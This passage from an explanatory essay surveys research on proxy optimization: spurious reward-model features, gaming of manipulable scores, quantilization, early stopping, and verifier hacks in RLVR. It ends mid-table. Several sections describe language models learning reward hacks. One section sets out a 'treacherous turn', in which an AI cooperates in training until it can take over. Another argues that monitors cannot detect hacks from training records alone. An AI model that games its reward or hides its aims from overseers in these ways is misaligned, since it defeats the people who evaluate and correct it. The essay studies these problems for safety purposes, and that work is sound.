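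Suppose m_Q is 0.2, m_L is 0.15 and r is 0.5, so that preferred answers are slightly longer than their quality explains. The equations give these weights:

| Training | Quality weight | Length weight | Length relative to quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only, β = 1 | 0.333 | 0.133 | 40% |
| KL penalty twice as strong | 0.167 | 0.067 | 40% |
| Ridge penalty of 1 on both weights | 0.173 | 0.107 | 62% |
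| Penalty of 1 on length only | 0.371 | 0.057 | 15% |

A stronger KL penalty shrinks both weights by the same proportion, so the trade-off between length and quality stays the same. A ridge penalty makes the trade-off worse because quality and length usually rise together, so the data vary least in the direction that separates them, and ridge suppresses that direction most. Early stopping is worse still, because the first training step sets the weights in proportion to m_Q and m_L, a ratio of 75%. Even if m_L were 0.1, the case of exact cancellation, where full training gives length no weight, a ridge penalty would give it some.

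More data doesn't solve the problem either. Moya and colleagues split the loss from a change in conditions into estimation error and error from the weights on spurious features. The second part remains however many comparisons the model is trained on. They tested this with a small neural network whose inputs included a shortcut feature that tracked quality with much less noise than the real quality features. When they reversed the correlation between quality and the spurious features, the network picked the better option only about 25% of the time, worse than guessing. That figure hardly changed as they increased the training set from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

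These experiments use strong, artificial correlations, and the damage in language models varies. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* compared training data with 10% and 90% spurious correlation and found that models often, but not always, did worse at 90%.

A spurious weight also does little harm while the correlation holds. If longer answers are still better, a reward model that gives them higher scores will still rank answers well. But training a language model against that reward can end the correlation by teaching the model to pad its answers.

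### Penalizing only the spurious direction

The last row of the table shows the effect of penalizing only length. The weight on length drops by more than half, and the weight on quality rises towards the 0.4 it would have if length were not available. Moya and colleagues get this effect by adding ties to the data, without changing the training objective. Ties are pairs of equally good answers that differ in spurious features, and they label one answer in each pair as the winner at random.

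When two answers are tied, quality gives no reason to prefer either. Any preference the model has must come from spurious features, and random labels contradict it half the time. A confident wrong preference raises the loss more than a confident right one lowers it, so training pushes the preference towards zero. If ties make up a share t of the data and their length differences have variance σ², they act like a penalty of tσ²/(1 − t) on length alone. The table's last row corresponds to t = 1/4 and σ² = 3.

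In the neural-network test, once the training set reached 32,000 pairs, having ties make up a quarter of them raised accuracy under reversed correlations from about 25% to about 70%. Moya and colleagues also trained a language model with 1 billion parameters to choose between hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better, while details such as building age and lobby size were only correlated with quality during training. The team compared ties in which these spurious details differed greatly, which they call informative ties, with ties in which they differed less.

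| Training | Same correlation | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With less informative ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With informative ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) shows that a tie has no effect if the model is already indifferent between the two answers, and that some ties increase the model's reliance on spurious features. The paper's simplest remedy is to use the ties on which the trained model has the strongest preference. On a similar hotel task with reversed correlations, 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ones.

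Tie training doesn't require anyone to list the spurious features, as long as the answers in some ties differ in those features. It also stops on its own once the unwanted preference reaches zero. By contrast, training on pairs where the better answer is deliberately shorter could overcorrect and teach a model to dislike length.

Tie training requires someone who can recognize when two answers are equally good. In a discussion of *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a reader asked what happens when judges can see only whether an answer looks good. The reply was that careful judgements can supply ties that correct for the errors of hasty ones, but can't take a model beyond what careful judges see. If careful judges rate a polished wrong answer as highly as a plain right one, calling the pair a tie trains the model to accept polish as a substitute for correctness.

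## Does restraint help against those who game the proxy?

Relying on a score doesn't change the noise in it, but it does change how people behave. If a basketball club pays bonuses according to a jumping test, recruits will practise the test. Apart from any effect on noise, restraint can help here because people gain less by manipulating a measure when decisions depend on it less. A club that gives the test less weight therefore gets scores that are less inflated by practice.

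### How a weaker rule gets better data

Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, built a simple model of this effect. Suppose the club wants each recruit's bonus to match their natural jumping ability, η. It sees only a test score x, and it pays βx + β₀. Recruits can raise their scores by training for the test, which doesn't make them better players. Raising a score by a costs a recruit a²/(2mγ), where γ is that recruit's gaming ability and m measures how easy the test is to game. The increase earns βa, so the recruit keeps going until the marginal cost, a/(mγ), equals β. The club therefore sees

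x = η + mβγ.

If β is zero, the club ignores the score, so no one games it and it reflects natural ability perfectly. A larger β increases the gaming in every score.

Gaming would do no harm to accuracy if everyone did the same amount, because the club could subtract it through β₀. The harm comes from differences in γ, since a high score may belong to a good jumper or to a good gamer. If η and γ are uncorrelated, each has a variance of 1, and β₀ cancels the average amount of gaming, the expected squared error of the bonus is

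(1 − β)² + m²β⁴.

The term (1 − β)² is the loss from responding too little to real differences in ability, and m²β⁴ is the loss from gaming. The gaming term contains β⁴ because a larger weight both encourages recruits to game more and passes more of the result on to the bonus, and the combined effect is squared. Cutting β by 10% cuts the gaming term by about a third.

The table compares four rules. A naive club sets β from data it collected before anyone had a reason to game, which gives β = 1. A club at the fixed point has re-estimated β on gamed scores until the estimate stops changing, which gives β = 1/(1 + m²β²). The committed optimum is the β that minimizes the error after recruits respond to it.

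| Rule | β when m = 1 | Error | β when m = 10 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Fixed point | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Committed optimum | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.77 |
| Ignore the score | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Restraint limits the damage from gaming, but it can't recover the information that gaming destroys. When m is 1, the naive rule is no better than ignoring the test, while the committed optimum removes 71% of the error. When m is 10, gaming is easier, the naive rule is much worse than ignoring the test, and even the best possible weight removes only 23% of the error. As gaming gets easier, the best weight β approaches zero and the test becomes useless.

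Most of the improvement comes from taking account of gaming at all. Going below the fixed point adds a little more, and in the uncorrelated case the optimum is never less than 79% of the fixed point. More data would be no reason to relax this restraint, because the club in the model already knows every average and variance exactly. Frankel and Kartik call their argument "orthogonal" to concerns about overfitting.

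### Why the club has to commit

Suppose m is 1 and the club announces a β of 0.59. After recruits respond, the club compares their scores with their real abilities and finds that the best weight for those scores is 0.74, which would have cut the error from 0.29 to 0.26. But if the club switches to 0.74, the next recruits game more and the error rises to 0.37. Repeated re-estimation eventually brings the club to the fixed point, where the error is 0.32. The club will therefore want to abandon the best rule, a β of 0.59, every time it looks at its own data.

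The club still benefits from setting β slightly below the fixed point. At the fixed point, it is using the scores it has as well as it can, so a tiny reduction in β makes its use of them almost no worse. The reduction also discourages gaming, which makes the scores more informative.

Re-estimation doesn't always converge. When m is 10, a club that re-estimates its rule each season from the latest scores ends up alternating between a β of about 0.99 and one of about 0.01. In one season it trusts the test almost completely and has an error of 96. The next season it almost ignores the test, so recruits stop gaming it, and the club trusts the test again after seeing clean scores.

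Competition also makes commitment difficult. A bank that gives credit scores less weight than the data justify is at a disadvantage to its competitors, even though lenders would get better information if they all did this. Frankel and Kartik suggest this may be a reason for governments to intervene.

The right amount of restraint also depends on who does the gaming. On an online marketplace, sellers who buy fake reviews may also tend to sell worse products. If so, gaming raises the lowest ratings most and narrows the spread of ratings, so the best rule may have to magnify the remaining differences. With a correlation of −0.5 between quality and gaming ability and an m of 0.2, the best β is about 1.02. This is still below every positive fixed point but slightly above the naive rule's β, so using the measure less than the original data suggest is no longer good advice.

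Frankel and Kartik also assume that gaming ability has no value of its own. A college may want students who are good at preparing for tests, and if it cares enough about that, the case for restraint can reverse.

### Correcting for gaming that everyone does equally

In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) study a statistician who fits a prediction rule to clean historical data and then publishes the rule. Later applicants manipulate their own data to get a higher prediction. All applicants face the same cost of manipulation, which the statistician knows.

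If raising a measure by an amount a takes effort (c/2)a², applicants raise a measure with coefficient b by b/c, which adds b²/c to their prediction. The total bias is the sum of the squared coefficients divided by c. With coefficients of 2 and 1 and a c of 10, everyone's prediction is 0.5 too high. Ridge regression penalizes this sum of squares, and halving both coefficients would cut the bias to 0.125. As the effort curve becomes extremely steep, the bias approaches the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which is what lasso penalizes.

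Ridge has a further advantage when several measures carry the same information, because it spreads the weight across them. A single coefficient of 2 produces a bias of 4/c, but two coefficients of 1 on interchangeable measures produce only 2/c. Averaging separately fitted models works similarly. Hennessy and Goodhart show that if two models have equal sums of squared coefficients and no measures in common, averaging them halves what applicants spend on manipulation.

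But penalizing the coefficients is only a rough substitute for correcting the bias directly, which a statistician who knows the costs can do. In the example, everyone's prediction is 0.5 too high, so the statistician can subtract 0.5 from the rule's constant term and leave the coefficients alone. This removes the bias without losing information, so the penalty can go back to whatever level suits the noise.

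Restraint still has one use here, reducing waste. Applicants keep spending resources to manipulate their data even though the correction cancels the benefit, because anyone who stopped would get too low a prediction. A statistician who cares only about accuracy ignores this waste and therefore chooses a lighter penalty than would be best for society.

The correction changes if costs depend on the percentage by which people exaggerate. In company accounts, for example, a large firm may find it easier than a small one to overstate revenue by a million. Manipulation then multiplies the true value by 1 + b/c, so the statistician has to lower the coefficient instead of subtracting a constant. If the clean data give a coefficient of 1 and c is 2, the statistician should publish 0.73. Firms will then exaggerate by 37%, and because 0.73 × 1.37 is 1, the true value has the same influence on the prediction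 as it had in the clean data.

Such a correction doesn't always exist. Firms want to understate their debt, for example, because it lowers the prediction. With the same c of 2, a published coefficient of −1 leads them to report half their debt, so true debt has an effective coefficient of −0.5. A harsher coefficient makes them hide so much more that the effect gets weaker, so no published rule can give true debt an effective coefficient below −0.5.

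Frankel and Kartik recommend restraint, while Hennessy and Goodhart recommend a correction, because they assume different things about those who game the measure. A designer can subtract gaming that is known and uniform. When gaming varies in ways the designer can't observe, subtraction fails, but giving the measure less weight helps.

### A field experiment in Kenya

Real gaming usually has both a predictable and an unpredictable part. The method in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) deals with both. It estimates how hard each behaviour is to manipulate and how much that difficulty varies between people, then chooses the rule that would predict best after people had responded to it. This mainly limits how much the rule relies on behaviours that are easy to manipulate.

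An ordinary penalty can instead make a rule easier to game. In one simulation, two unrelated behaviours predict the outcome, with true weights of 1.4 and 1. The more predictive behaviour is also eight times easier to manipulate. As the lasso penalty grows, it shrinks both weights by similar amounts, so the behaviour with a weight of 1 drops out first and the rule depends entirely on the one that is easier to manipulate.

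In another simulation, where gaming was severe, ordinary regression had a squared error of 0.25 on clean data and about 4,200 after people responded. Retraining alternated between two bad rules, much as in the club example. The robust rule had an error of 6.9, far lower than ordinary regression's, but ignoring all three behaviours would have given an error of only about 10.

The field experiment imitated Kenya's digital credit apps, which decide on loans by analysing how applicants use their phones. At the time, 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending, so they offered payments instead. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded more than a thousand features of phone use, such as the number of calls and texts.

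In some weeks participants had no reason to change their behaviour. In others the app paid them for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call, which let the researchers estimate manipulation costs. In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as having a certain characteristic, such as a high income. The researchers randomly assigned either a standard lasso rule or the robust rule, and either kept the rule secret or showed participants the formula and an earnings calculator. Each rule used at most three behaviours.

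Some behaviors were much easier to manipulate than others. An incentive of one cent per action would lead a typical participant to send about 29 more texts but make only two more calls. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulation twice as easy as those at the 10th. The table shows how the two rules for income differed.

| Behaviour | Lasso (cents per action) | Robust rule | Estimated manipulation cost |
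|---|---|---|---|
| Calls made | 0.625 | 0.542 | 0.480 |
| Texts sent | −0.395 | −0.107 | 0.035 |
| Texts received | 0.065 | 0 | 0.037 |
| Evening texts, sent or received | 0 | −0.121 | 0.057 |

The robust rule reduced the weight on calls by 13% and on texts sent by 73%. Hennessy and Goodhart's formula, b²/c, helps explain the difference. At these costs, texts sent would account for about four-fifths of the average inflation under the lasso rule, even though calls have a larger coefficient.

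The next table gives the typical error in dollars, measured as the root mean squared difference between what the rule paid people and what it should have paid them. It combines the results for income, intelligence and the other characteristics.

| Condition | Lasso | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| No incentive to manipulate | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Rule in use, kept secret | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Rule in use, published | 4.64 | 4.13 |

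Publishing the lasso rule raised its error by 23%. When both rules were published, the robust rule's error was 11% lower than the lasso rule's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). The published robust rule's error was only 9.3% higher than that of the secret lasso rule. For income alone, the robust rule's advantage was 5%, which could easily be due to chance.

This is good evidence that restraint aimed at easily manipulated behaviours helps, but the setting was a weak test of how useful such rules can be. Phone data explained less than 3% of the variation in income and in intelligence, and the typical error was larger than the average payment under either rule. The researchers' model also overestimated the threat of manipulation. It predicted an error of $7.78 for the published lasso rule, but the actual error was $4.64. Its prediction of $4.02 for the robust rule was close.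 The experiment didn't include a lasso rule with a heavier penalty, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from aiming the restraint and how much came from having more of it.

Few organizations can run an experiment like this before they publish a rule. In the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) examined the cheaper method of asking people how they thought Kenyans would respond to incentives. Respondents guessed poorly, judging calls to be about 1.4 times as costly to manipulate as texts, while the experiment put the ratio at about 14. Even so, the model predicted that an income rule based on these guesses would achieve about 80% of the improvement available from the experimental estimates. It predicted no improvement for intelligence, where there was little to gain.

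Secrecy worked fairly well in the experiment. When participants could see the rule, 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction it rewarded, compared with 39% when they had to guess. Participants who had to guess how to look like high earners seem to have made fewer calls and sent more texts, the opposite of what the rule rewarded. But participants had only a few dollars at stake each week, and a determined adversary can learn a secret rule by testing it. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report about a fraudster who studied a lender's decisions for several months with 30 SIM cards, took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

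### Adversaries who pass every check

The fraudster only needed to look like an acceptable borrower. Restraint helps much less against someone like this than against an adversary who depends on extreme scores.

Suppose that two of a club's hundred recruits secretly work for gamblers and will lose important games on purpose. If they can fake any score they like in the trials, a club that signs the top scorer will always sign one of them. If the club instead picks at random from the top ten, the risk falls to 20%. This is the upper limit that quantilization guarantees, ten times the 2% risk of picking a recruit at random. In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant points out that adversaries can more easily manipulate a few cases with extreme proxy values than all cases. Restraint helps because manipulating a few extreme cases no longer guarantees that one of them will be chosen.

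Now suppose that the two recruits play as well as they can in every trial, and that they are no better or worse than the others. The risk is 2% whether the club signs the top scorer, picks from the top ten or picks at random. Trial scores contain no information about who will lose on purpose, so the covariance between score and loyalty is zero, and restraint doesn't change the risk. A KL penalty fails for the same reason.

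The quantilization bound can even be falsely reassuring here. The club has never seen a recruit lose a trial on purpose, so it may estimate the baseline's harm as zero, which makes the bound zero too. The theorem still holds, but the estimate comes from games in which the adversaries had no reason to cause harm. They cause harm when a game is important, not when their scores are unusually high, so a recruit whose score is well within the range the club has checked can still betray it.

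Garrabrant's main example of this kind of failure is an AI system that makes a "treacherous turn". The goal is for the system to do what people want indefinitely, and the proxy is whether it does so in training, while it has too little power to take over. A system with other aims can score well by cooperating until it has enough power to pursue them. Stopping training early or choosing a system with a slightly lower score doesn't help distinguish such a system from one that would keep cooperating.

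He sees a similar danger in an idealized method of prediction that considers every computable explanation of the data and gives simpler ones more weight. Some of those explanations might contain agents who predict accurately for a long time to gain influence, and then distort the predictions that matter to them. A longer record of accurate predictions wouldn't rule them out, because accuracy is how they gain influence.

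Limiting how far the optimizer moves from the baseline can still protect against such adversaries if the baseline excludes them. If the club chooses only among players it has known and trusted for years, and none of them works for gamblers, it can't pick a traitor. But that protection comes from the club's knowledge of those players, which it couldn't have learned from trial scores. To find a traitor among strangers, the club would need independent information, such as an audit that recruits can't anticipate.

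### Optimizing a simple proxy harder

Garrabrant tentatively suggests the opposite of restraint, which is to choose a very simple proxy and optimize it so hard that adversaries have little or no control over the result.

His example is a plan to reach Mars. Suppose someone has a complicated goal that includes getting there, and uses a complicated search to find a plan. An adversary within the search might propose building a superintelligent AI that gets people to Mars but also kills them. If the search looks only for the fastest way to Mars, any extra step that serves the adversary may slow the plan down, in which case the search would choose a plan without that step.

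Restraint has a real cost because it gives an adversary room to add steps to the plan. If the fastest plan takes 100 days and the search accepts anything under 150, the adversary has 50 days for those steps. Insisting on the fastest plan removes that slack, but it keeps out harmful additions only if every one of them makes the plan slower. If building the AI would speed up the journey, optimizing harder would select the adversary's plan.

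Even a plan with no adversary behind it could be deadly. Garrabrant says the fastest journey would probably involve tiny self-directed machines that never switch off and acceleration that humans can't survive. The method would replace an adversarial failure with an extremal one. He says it "is just all I have" and stresses that it isn't a good plan.

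## Can anyone tell how much restraint is enough?

Every form of restraint has a setting, such as the number of candidates, the penalty per nat or the step at which training stops. In the three-output example, quality peaked at a λ of about 29, but finding that value required the true qualities, which someone with only the proxy doesn't have. The proxy score can't show where to stop because it keeps rising after the goal has peaked. Choosing the setting therefore requires information about the goal from outside the proxy, and the methods for choosing it differ mainly in how much of that information they need.

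### Held-out data and repeated errors

Cross-validation supplies the outside information when the problem is noise. The noise in the held-out data is unrelated to the noise in the training data, so a rule that has fit chance features of its sample predicts the held-out cases worse. As training goes on, the held-out error falls and then rises, and the statistician keeps the version with the lowest held-out error.

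As with confounding, testing on held-out data fails when those data contain the same mistake as the training data. If raters consistently give long answers half a point too much, the held-out error is lowest for a rule that gives long answers the same extra half point. A larger held-out sample only estimates the wrong value more precisely. A developer who scores answers to new prompts with the old reward model also repeats the error.

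A developer who has some goal scores may be able to predict the peak. Gao and colleagues chose their formula for best-of-n sampling after looking at results for up to 1,000 candidates, then used it to predict gold scores for up to 60,000. In principle, a developer could estimate α and β under gentle optimization and calculate the peak, d = α/(2β), before reaching it. But estimating α and β requires gold scores. Gao and colleagues also tried to fit a formula to the proxy scores but didn't find a satisfactory one.

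### Fixed stopping points and warning signs

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a reason to doubt that there is a rule of thumb for when to stop training, such as always stopping at step 200. They trained a language model with 4 billion parameters on answers that another language model graded against written criteria. They biased the grades by adding 0.5 to the grade of any answer with a certain feature, such as praising itself or using particular words. Because they recorded the grades with and without this bonus, they could see when the model began to exploit it.

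Six of their eight combinations of task and bias led to hacking, which began between steps 68 and 478. Stopping at step 200 would have been too late for three of these runs and more than 250 steps too early for two others. Hacking began sooner when the favoured feature was already common among good answers. On the instruction-following task, it began at step 116 for a feature whose odds were slightly higher in successful answers than in others, and at step 478 for one whose odds were about half as high. To predict the onset from this pattern, a developer would need to know which feature the grader overrates and which answers are good.

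*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared several warning signs in a simulation of a platform that trains many models at once. Of the simulated runs that used a reward model, 60% eventually hacked it and 40% kept improving.

| Stop a run when | Hacking runs stopped | Healthy runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| It reaches a fixed point (50% or 65% of training) | 100% | 64.5% |
| The training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% |
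| An independent evaluation falls twice in a row | 99.3% | 1.5% |

The training loss is a poor guide to when to stop because it levels off at about the same time in both kinds of run. An independent evaluation works well, and the platform doesn't have to predict the peak because it can go back to the best version it saved. But Zhang and colleagues assumed the shape of every curve, and they assumed that the evaluation score tracks true quality except for random noise. Their result therefore shows the benefit of evaluation only for a platform that already has a sound one.

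### Early stopping with a guarantee

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* derives a stopping rule that requires only one fact about the goal. The paper covers environments with a finite number of situations and actions. It describes each policy by its occupancy (how often the policy takes each action in each situation), which is also the measure used in Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. A policy's expected reward is the sum of each frequency times the reward for that action in that situation, so a reward function defines a direction in which reward rises fastest.

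Let θ be the angle between the proxy's direction and the goal's, ignoring any differences that no policy could affect. If θ is zero, the proxy and the goal rank all policies the same way. If θ is less than 90° and training starts inside the solid, moving straight in the proxy's direction also raises the goal. Eventually the policy reaches a face, for example because it has stopped taking some action entirely. After that, training can raise the proxy only by moving along that face. The path now makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction, and φ increases with each new face.

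The proxy keeps rising as long as φ is below 90°. But in the worst case, the goal's direction lies on the far side of the proxy's, at an angle of φ + θ from the path, and the goal starts to fall once that sum exceeds 90°. Training should therefore stop when φ exceeds 90° − θ, which is when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times the gain from moving straight in the proxy's direction. That threshold is 17% of the full rate for a θ of 10°, 50% for 30° and 87% for 60°. The slope of the proxy curve is thus a useful stopping signal, but only for someone who has an upper limit on θ.

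If φ never decreases during training, this stopping point gives the best worst-case result on the path. In 19.3% of 30,400 simulated cases with small grids, trees and random environments, performance on the goal rose and then fell under unrestrained optimization. The stopping rule prevented the fall in every such case. In the other 80.7%, the strongest optimization gave the best result, so stopping early could only lose reward.

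Losses varied widely around the averages of 10% to 44%. In the random environments, half the runs lost about 0.1% or less. In a grid with a cliff edge, the median loss was over 40%, and a quarter of runs lost at least 71%. Even in runs where the goal would have fallen, a rough fitted line suggests that the rule beat full optimization on average only when the fall exceeded about a fifth of the possible range. The rule suits cases where any decline would be very harmful.

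In these simulations the goal was known, so the angle θ was too. In practice, a developer might estimate θ from the amount of training data or by asking experts to evaluate some behaviour directly. Overestimating θ stops training sooner than necessary but is still safe, whereas underestimating it can be as bad as using no restraint.

The paper also sketches a way to consult experts only when needed. Training runs until performance on some goal consistent with the current θ could start to fall. The experts then supply a better proxy and a smaller θ before training continues. The paper proves that this reaches the best policy for the true goal if every new θ is a valid limit and θ shrinks towards zero, which is a lot to ask of experts.

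### Calibrating on a sample of the goal

A developer who can measure the goal for some outputs doesn't need an angle. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use such measurements to choose the number of candidates in best-of-n sampling. They convert each proxy score to its percentile u among the baseline's outputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. If v(u) is the average goal value at that percentile, the expected goal value with n candidates is

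f(n) = ∫ v(u)·n·u^(n−1) du,

with the integral running from 0 to 1. At the peak, the derivative is zero, which gives

∫ v(u)·(1 + n·log u)·u^(n−1) du = 0.

Their algorithm, HedgeTune, solves this equation using a list of outputs that each have a proxy score and a goal score. It also tunes a softer version of best-of-n, which picks each candidate with probability proportional to exp(λu). The condition for the peak is again that a covariance equals zero.

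If quality rises with the percentile and then falls, as it usually does in overoptimization, f has at most one turning point, so solving the equation finds the only peak. Khalaf and colleagues state that this holds for any bounded goal, but that claim is too strong. Suppose outputs are worth 1 if they score between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 1%, and 0 otherwise. The expected value rises to 0.63 with three candidates, falls to 0.29 with 25, and then climbs towards 1.

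They tested the method with a 44-million-parameter reward model as the proxy and a larger one, trained on human preferences, as the goal. They scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. When the goal score rose and then fell, tuning found the peak. The best setting left the baseline unchanged when the proxy always conflicted with the goal. In an artificial test where proxy and goal disagreed only on the top 5% of answers, the tuned soft version scored about 10% higher on the goal than ordinary best-of-n from around 50 candidates.

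A goal that is itself a model can easily score millions of answers, but people can't label that many. Their labels also have to cover the scores that the optimizer will reach. With 100 candidates, the winner averages the 99th percentile, but a random sample of 300 labeled answers contains only about three from the top 1%.

Quantilization can make do with labels from ordinary outputs. Suppose proxy and goal both run from 0 to 1, and the average gap between them under the baseline is at most k. Sampling from the top fraction q makes no output more than 1/q times as likely, so the average gap can grow to at most k/q. If the proxy scores are spread evenly over the range, the expected proxy score is 1 − q/2, and the expected goal value is at least

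1 − q/2 − k/q.

This is highest at q = √(2k), so a developer who has measured reliability can calculate how hard to optimize. The table gives the best q for a developer who checks a random sample of baseline outputs and finds no gaps. The limit on k is the 95% confidence upper bound from that sample, which is about three divided by the sample size.

| Outputs checked | Limit on k | Best fraction to sample from | Guaranteed goal value |
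|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.01 | 14% | 0.86 |
| 3,000 | 0.001 | 4.5% | 0.96 |
| 30,000 | 0.0001 | 1.4% | 0.99 |

Even finding no hacks in 300 checked outputs justifies sampling only from about the top seventh of outputs by proxy score. Making this fraction, q, ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many checks, because the unchecked outputs could still include a rare hack. If the proxy also estimates its own uncertainty, the system can do better by skipping the highest-scoring outputs when their scores are the least certain.

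The next table compares what each method needs to know about the goal, and when.

| Method | Information about the goal | When |
|---|---|---|
| Angle-based early stopping | An upper limit on the angle between proxy and goal | Before training |
| Quantilization with a measured k | Goal values for a sample of baseline outputs | Before optimization |
| Penalties based on correlation (Liu and colleagues) | The correlation between proxy and goal under the baseline | Before training |
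| Tuned best-of-n | Goal values across the whole range of proxy scores | Before use |
| Stopping when an evaluation falls | A series of goal measurements | During training |

Only the last method provides evidence about outputs that training has made common. The others depend on an estimate made in advance, and if that estimate is wrong, the proxy score won't correct it.

### When hacks outgrow correct answers

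Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), who also worked on the tie-training method for spurious features, prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* how little anyone can learn without such evidence. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic verifier, such as a set of tests for a program, accepts or rejects each answer. Moya and colleagues assume that the verifier never changes and accepts every correct answer, but also accepts some wrong ones, which are the hacks.

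Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts an answer, and q the share of accepted answers that are hacks. The probability of a correct answer is p(1 − q). It falls while the reward rises if the hacked share grows fast enough, which in terms of rates of change means

p·(rate of q) > (1 − q)·(rate of p).

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted answers shift towards hacks, and the right side is the correctness gained from more acceptance.

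To find when q grows, Moya and colleagues analyse idealized training that follows the exact gradient of the reward in infinitely small steps. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct answers, hacks and rejected answers. The log of the ratio of hacks to correct answers then changes at the rate

p(1 − p)·[(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q·|s_H − s_G|²].

The second term in the brackets, which Moya and colleagues call hack bias, is never negative. It arises because hacks contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of accepted answers. The first term, which they call leakage, is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers. For example, correct answers might sound more confident than rejected ones, and hacks more confident still. If leakage is negative enough to outweigh hack bias, the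 hacked share shrinks.

In the simplest case, a system has one correct answer, one hack and one rejected answer, with a separate parameter for each. The expression in brackets then equals 2q − 1, so the ratio of hacks to correct answers grows exactly when hacks already make up more than half of the accepted answers. The ideal KL-penalized policy would keep that ratio fixed, but real training can amplify whichever group is more common.

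Moya and colleagues tested the condition on a small artificial task with eight prompts and 48 possible answers to each. The acceptance rate started at two-thirds. When hacks started as 10% of accepted answers, correctness rose throughout training. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the start. They then held the initial share at 30% and changed only the features of the rejected answers. Depending on those features, correctness fell early, fell late or didn't fall at all. So knowing the exact initial share of hacks isn't enough to predict when to stop.

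### Identical records for different truths

Suppose a set of tests accepts two programs, A and B. In one world, A is correct and B fails on inputs the tests omit. In another, the reverse is true. If we train the same model from the same parameters in both worlds, with the same random draws, it writes the same programs, gets the same rewards and makes the same updates. By induction, the two training records are identical at every step, and so is anything calculated from them, such as gradients or KL divergences.

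Moya and colleagues draw three conclusions from this argument.

- Nobody can reliably detect hacks from the record. A monitor that sounds an alarm in a world with hacks sounds it just as often in a world where every accepted answer is correct.
- Nobody can reliably identify hacks, even knowing that some exist. For any accepted answer, a monitor's verdict is wrong at least half the time in one of two possible worlds.
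- No adjustment based on the record can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers. An adjustment that makes B rarer and A no rarer is right in the first world, but in the second it removes correct answers and keeps the hacks.

More training data doesn't help, because the same verifier produces the same rewards in both worlds.

The proofs are short, and in a sense their conclusion is built into the set-up, which allows any accepted answer to be right or wrong. People usually know more than the set-up assumes, such as that a program that rewrites its own tests is cheating, or that self-praise doesn't improve medical advice. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads the prompts, answers and scores in a training log, and it could often find where hacking began. This is consistent with the proofs because the agent already knows something about what a good answer looks like, which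 rules out many of the possible worlds. The proofs do rule out a method that needs no such knowledge and works for every flaw a verifier might have.

### What a penalty can still guarantee

A KL penalty depends on the current policy and the baseline, while gradient regularization depends on the reward and how it changes with the parameters. Neither depends on which accepted answers are correct, so training with either penalty follows the same path in both worlds. Neither penalty can therefore guarantee fewer hacks without a loss of correct answers. Ackermann and colleagues' good results with gradient regularization are consistent with this because they come from particular tasks.

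The KL penalty limits how much the rate of hacking can change. Idealized training that starts at the baseline, with acceptance p₀ and a penalty of β per nat, never lowers the reward minus the penalty. Since acceptance can't exceed 1, the KL divergence K from the baseline can't exceed (1 − p₀)/β. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any set of outputs, including the hacks, then changes by at most √(K/2).

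For example, if the verifier accepts 60% of the baseline's answers and β is 10, K is at most 0.04, and hacks can rise by at most 14 percentage points. A developer who finds that 2% of the baseline's answers are hacks then knows that the share will stay below about 16%. Guaranteeing a rise of at most one point with this bound requires a β of 2,000. But the bound applies equally to correct answers, so they could rise by no more than one point either. A β that large is enough restraint to guarantee almost no increase in hacks, but it gives up nearly all the possible improvement.

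Gradient regularization has no such limit, since its penalty can vanish on hacks as well as on correct answers. In Moya and colleagues' artificial task, hacks became more common with gradient regularization, as they did with no restraint. Moya and colleagues also evaluated the same training runs with the labels of correct answers and hacks swapped. With a strong penalty, training at first reduced hacks and increased correct answers under one labeling, and did the reverse under the other. Later, both correct answers and hacks became more common. Changing the strength of the penalty changed which labeling it favored, and nothing in the record showed which labeling was true.

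### Buying the missing information with audits

An audit tells the developer whether one accepted answer is correct, which rules out every possible world where that answer's label would be different. Moya and colleagues use audits to add a correction to training. They estimate the direction that would make the audited hacks more common, remove the part that would change overall acceptance, and move the parameters in the opposite direction. Acceptance keeps growing at the same rate for the moment, so a correct answer replaces each hack that the correction removes.

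They tested this on a language model with half a billion parameters. Each prompt gave six digits and a key for replacing each one with a pair of digits, so the answer had twelve. The verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt also contained a hint that had the right last two digits but at least one error before them, and copying the hint counted as a hack. Before reinforcement learning, the model learned from a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and answers that the verifier rejects. Each run then used only 320 answers and no KL penalty. The table gives averages over five runs on new prompts.

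| Training | Accepted | Correct | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
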